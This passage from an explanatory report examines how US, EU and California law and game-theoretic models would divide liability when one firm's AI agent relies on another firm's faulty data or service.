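Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, examine what other claims might be available under US law. The answer depends largely on whether a court treats an agent as a product or a service. A manufacturer is usually strictly liable for a defective product, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A service provider is usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

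L's owner could be negligent in choosing an agent or in supervising it. Gabison and Xian expect a claim of negligent selection when a person chose the agent, and a claim of negligent supervision when that agent then chose others. The care required depends on the risk, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

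L's owner could also be vicariously liable, which means being liable for someone else's wrongdoing without being at fault itself. A firm that hires an independent contractor does not normally take on this liability, but courts look at how much control the firm had over the work. Detailed instructions to D could reduce errors, but they could also strengthen the argument that L's owner controlled D's work.

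Gabison and Xian report that courts dislike dividing liability by contribution when several firms' agents cause a harm together, because the contributions are hard to estimate. If a court cannot separate the causes, it imposes joint and several liability. It may also infer carelessness from the harm itself if the system is too opaque to explain.

They recommend that the firms settle the split by contract, for example according to value. If the owners in the market-report example divided the loss of 60 in the same proportions as the fee, 58 : 19 : 13, they would pay about 38.7, 12.7 and 8.7. This is easy to calculate, but A's owner would pay for an error that A had nothing to do with, and D's owner would pay less than a third of its fault-based share.

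Gabison and Xian analyzed only systems of up to tens of agents, because they did not expect larger ones to become practical soon. Anthropic's thousand-agent run has since shown that much larger teams can work, but it did not test how to divide liability between firms.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software among them. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

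Member states have until 9 December to bring the necessary national laws into force. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so courts in a state that misses the deadline would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible. National rules may also differ on a few points. A state may, for example, keep an existing rule that makes manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, if it notifies the European Commission by the same date. A firm that sells agents in several countries therefore has to check the law in each.

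The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) would not help the client recover its 60. The explanatory recitals in the text prepared for adoption state that AI systems are products but information is not, and they rule out claims for purely financial loss. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for injury, certain property damage and the loss of non-professional data. A company that loses money by following a bad report has to rely on contract law or other national rules.

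#### A consumer case with the same two firms

The directive would matter more if L's owner sold households an agent that controls their heating using a continuous temperature feed from D. Suppose a wrong reading makes the agent turn the heating off on a freezing night, a pipe bursts, and the flood does 60 of damage to a homeowner's furniture.

The heating agent is a product, and D's feed probably counts as a component. The recitals give a similar example, the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. L's owner is liable for the whole damage even if only D's feed was defective, as long as the feed was within that owner's control. D's owner is liable too. The homeowner can collect the 60 from either owner, and no contract can limit the homeowner's claim.

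National law then governs what the owner that paid can recover from the other. D's owner has a defence if the defect came from L's design or instructions, for instance if L had asked for a regional average instead of the local temperature. L's owner may also have agreed not to recover anything from a software component's maker if the maker was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. If such an agreement covers D's feed, L's owner bears the whole loss.

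The rules on evidence reduce the homeowner's need to trace the error. Once the homeowner presents a plausible case, a court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a firm refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the homeowner shows that the defect or link is likely. The firms can rebut these presumptions. According to the recitals, the court also presumes a defect if a log that the law required the product to keep is missing.

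These provisions help an injured person and not L's owner, who may still need a good trace to recover anything from D's owner.

#### Suppliers chosen at run time

The directive is less clear about a supplier that L's agent finds while running. A component is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates it, or authorises or consents to someone else integrating it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a service.

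L's owner could argue that it only made the connection to D possible. The homeowner could reply that L's own software chose D and integrated the feed. The homeowner's argument looks stronger because L's owner designed its agent to find suppliers, but courts have yet to interpret the new rules.

If the homeowner loses that argument, D's owner may still be liable if D is itself a product. If no manufacturer, importer or other responsible firm in the EU can be identified, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the homeowner's request. The same can apply to an online marketplace whose presentation suggests that it supplies the product itself. If every liable firm is insolvent, member states may compensate the injured person through a public or private scheme, but the directive does not require them to.

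### California's AB 316

California has passed a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

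The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that nobody had yet tested the autonomy defence in court. Its example is a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. At an unmarked road closure, the software accelerates and the car injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury by doing so. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the software made its own decision, but it can argue that the car's manufacturer should have included a manual override.

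According to the analysis, the pedestrian would recover less if other parties shared the fault. In California injury cases, that is true of harms such as pain and suffering, but defendants remain jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability and eliminate arguments about foreseeability. The final text resolves much of this objection by expressly allowing evidence about foreseeability. Courts may still struggle to distinguish the permitted argument that nobody could have foreseen an agent's decision from the prohibited argument that the agent acted on its own.

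In the market report example, L's owner could not escape liability by saying that L had decided on its own to trust D's figure, but could still argue that D's owner was mostly at fault. AB 316 does not specify how a court should divide the 60 between the two owners, and it would not help the client identify D's owner.

### When no person chose the supplier

In a June 2026 commentary for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that AB 316 and most other legal proposals assume a single agent with a known developer and a person who authorised it. That assumption fails if company X's agent hires company Y's, which calls company Z's, and no person chose the combination.

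- The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer selects the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the lead agent's developer "assembled" a product from parts that it never chose.
- Vicarious liability requires a principal that authorised the work. A firm may not even know which agents acted on its behalf.
- Dividing fault among several wrongdoers requires evidence of what each contributed, but most systems do not record what passed between agents.

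The lack of records seems the most serious of these problems. Human contractors also hire subcontractors their clients never approve, and the contractors remain bound by their promises. Choosing a supplier automatically does not change what L's owner promised the client, but without records the owner may be unable to prove a claim against anyone else.

Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the autonomy defence when several companies' systems interact. But as worded, it denies the defence to every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI in question. It is less clear whether L's owner "used" D's agent if L hired it without anyone knowing.

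Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, including the instructions, the output and the developer of the agent that acted, and a standard way to verify each agent's identity. Lawmakers would then choose one of three rules for dividing liability: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the lead agent's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer can show otherwise. The presumption would need some adjustment where one firm develops the lead agent and another runs it, because the firm that runs it may control which suppliers the agent can use.

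Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs only targeted changes to handle AI. Herbosch notes that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear how a treatment affected a patient's recovery. Kolt (2026) is less confident in the usual remedies, because monitoring and enforcement may not work well when agents make decisions that are hard to interpret and act at great speed and scale. The malpractice comparison helps with the standard of proof, but a court cannot apply any standard to a handoff that left no record.

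### Bonds and limits on long chains

Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that could provide compensation even if a supplier disappears. Before starting work, the supplier deposits a bond in escrow. The buyer's software treats the work as successful unless the buyer challenges it within an agreed period and deposits a matching bond. If an automatic check cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the supplier loses its bond.

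A bond of 40 from D's owner would cover its share of the client's loss if the contract sent the forfeited money to L's owner. This would work even if nobody knew who D's owner was. But 40 is more than twice D's share of the fee for a successful report, and a small supplier might not be able to set that much aside for every job.

Bonds also work poorly for errors that take time to appear. If the dispute period ends in April and the client discovers the wrong figure in June, D's owner already has the bond back. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, D's reputation score would then fall, which may discourage future carelessness but does not repay the client.

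One proposal for long chains of agents is to set "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything later agents do or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Since an agent cannot owe damages, its owner would have to authorise it in advance to accept liability, probably up to a fixed amount.

The option to stop could be misused if the client approves without being able to judge the risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper against putting people into a chain just to absorb liability. A firebreak should therefore show the client which supplier the agent wants to use, what could go wrong and who would pay.

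### Dividing damages in the order of the mistakes

Courts usually have no formula for dividing a loss between wrongdoers. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) provides one based on cooperative game theory. The formula starts from a group's potential damage, the loss its members would have caused without the others. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the approach to successive mistakes, where each adds to the harm from the earlier ones.

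Suppose D's wrong figure leads the client to spend 24 on unnecessary stock. The client then asks L to confirm the figure. L confirms it without checking, and the client loses another 36. If D had supplied the right figure, L's failure to check would have done no harm. The potential damages, written v as before, are

v({D}) = 24, v({L}) = 0, v({D, L}) = 60.

D's owner bears the first 24 of the loss alone. The other 36 required both mistakes, so the Shapley value splits it equally between the two owners. D's owner pays 24 + 18 = 42 and L's owner pays 18.

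A court may think that one party behaved worse than the other. In a weighted Shapley value, the parties share the joint part according to weights that reflect their misconduct. If w is the weight on L's owner, between 0 and 1, the payments are

D's owner: 24 + 36(1 − w), L's owner: 36w.

If the court considers L's conduct twice as bad as D's, w is 2/3, so D's owner pays 36 and L's owner pays 24.

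Dehez and Ferey call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers has grounds to object to it. Here, D's owner must pay at least 24 and L's owner at most 36. L's owner could object to paying 40, because L's mistake added only 36 to the loss. They also show that one can work out the weights behind any acceptable judgment from the payments it orders. If a court orders L's owner to pay 27, it has put three quarters of the responsibility for the joint part on L's owner.

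Ferey and Dehez relate this calculation to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law that recommends dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In the example, causation separates the 24 from the 36, and responsibility determines how the owners share the 36. Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-Based Allocation of Cartel Damages*, similarly use the Shapley value to divide the compensation owed by firms that fixed prices together.

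The formula makes a court's reasoning easier to check, but it does not supply the weights. The court also needs to know how much harm would have occurred without L's mistake, which may require rerunning the job or finding evidence about what the client would have done.

The split concerns what the wrongdoers owe each other, but the client may be able to claim more from one of them than its share. If a court treats the first 24 as a separate harm caused by D's mistake, joint and several liability covers only the remaining 36. L's owner could still owe the client the full 60 under a contract that promised accurate figures.

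### Why partial liability can produce too many handoffs

Liability also affects how many agents a developer uses. Each handoff can lose information and make the work harder to audit, and people other than the developer may bear part of the resulting harm. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation* (2026) models this as a two-stage game.

1. A regulator sets a liability share γ, greater than 0 and at most 1. It represents how much of the harm from handoffs the developers have to bear.
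2. Knowing γ, the developers decide where to divide a sequential workflow between agents.

The model assumes that work moves through the workflow in a fixed direction and that developers respond to the costs they bear. For its main results, it also treats the number of handoffs as continuous instead of a whole number. Hoshino proves that when γ is below 1, developers divide the work among more agents than is best for everyone.

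A simpler example shows why. Suppose that successive handoffs bring gains of 12, 9, 7, 5 and 2, and that each also causes a loss of 6 from missing information and auditing. The best number of handoffs is three, because the fourth would gain only 5. If developers bear half the loss, they add the fourth anyway, because they gain 5 from it and lose only 3. Other people bear the remaining loss of 3.

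Full liability would prevent this waste if enforcement were free. When enforcement is costly, Hoshino's regulator raises γ until the benefit of a further increase equals the extra enforcement cost. The remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss to a quarter. Cheaper tracing could therefore reduce the loss considerably if proving who was at fault accounts for much of the enforcement cost.

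The model applies most directly to developers who plan a workflow in advance. If agents choose their own suppliers at run time, a developer can still limit the number of handoffs but may not know what each additional one will cost. The proof does not show how much over-delegation occurs in real systems.

### Should the lead firm pay for everything?

If L's owner were strictly liable, the client could sue one firm without having to find out which agent caused the error. L's owner would also have a reason to check the data and choose suppliers carefully. Dividing liability by fault would give D's owner a direct reason to be careful, but only if someone can trace errors back to D.

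To compare the rules, suppose D's data contains an error that will cost the client 60 unless someone checks the data. Checking would cost D's owner 20 and L's owner 30. The fault shares are still 40 for D's owner and 20 for L's, and each owner acts only to reduce its own expected costs.

| Rule | Tracing succeeds 30% of the time | Tracing succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| L's owner pays 60 and recovers nothing | L checks, at a cost of 30 | L checks, at a cost of 30 |
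| Each owner pays only its fault share | Nobody checks, and 60 is lost | D checks, at a cost of 20 |
| L's owner pays 60 and recovers 40 if it can trace the error | L checks, at a cost of 30 | D checks, at a cost of 20 |

If the loss is divided by fault and tracing is poor, D's owner expects to pay 0.3 × 40 = 12, so it doesn't spend 20 to check the data. L's owner won't spend 30 to avoid paying 20. With better tracing, D's owner expects to pay 32, so it checks the data.

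If L's owner must pay everything and can recover nothing, it always checks, even though D could do so more cheaply. Gabison and Xian make the related point that liability for the lead agent alone gives nobody a reason to improve the subcontractors. L's owner could pay D's owner to be more careful, but would again face the problem of hidden effort.

The rule that works best in this example makes L's owner fully liable, with a right to recover from D's owner. L's owner checks when tracing is poor, and D's owner checks when tracing is good. The EU directive's rule for consumer injuries is much the same, except that the consumer can also claim directly from the component's maker. If L's owner agrees not to recover anything from a small supplier, the result is the same as in the first row of the table, and L's owner has to check.

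Real firms may not respond this neatly. *Several liability with sequential care* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people took turns investing in safety and shared liability for any harm. In some versions, one of them could become insolvent. Participants did not behave as the theory predicted, partly because they cared about fairness and how the other person had treated them. Software that minimises its owner's costs might follow the theory more closely, but the experiment did not test that.

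The strongest objection to full liability is that L's owner may be unable to pay. A firm could run its lead agent through a company with almost no assets, collect the fees and let the company fail after a large claim. Strict liability would then give the client a claim that the company couldn't pay, which is the same problem L's owner has with D's indemnity. A law that made lead firms liable for the whole deliverable would probably also need to require insurance or a bond. Small lead firms would find that expensive and might use only large suppliers that could afford to repay them.
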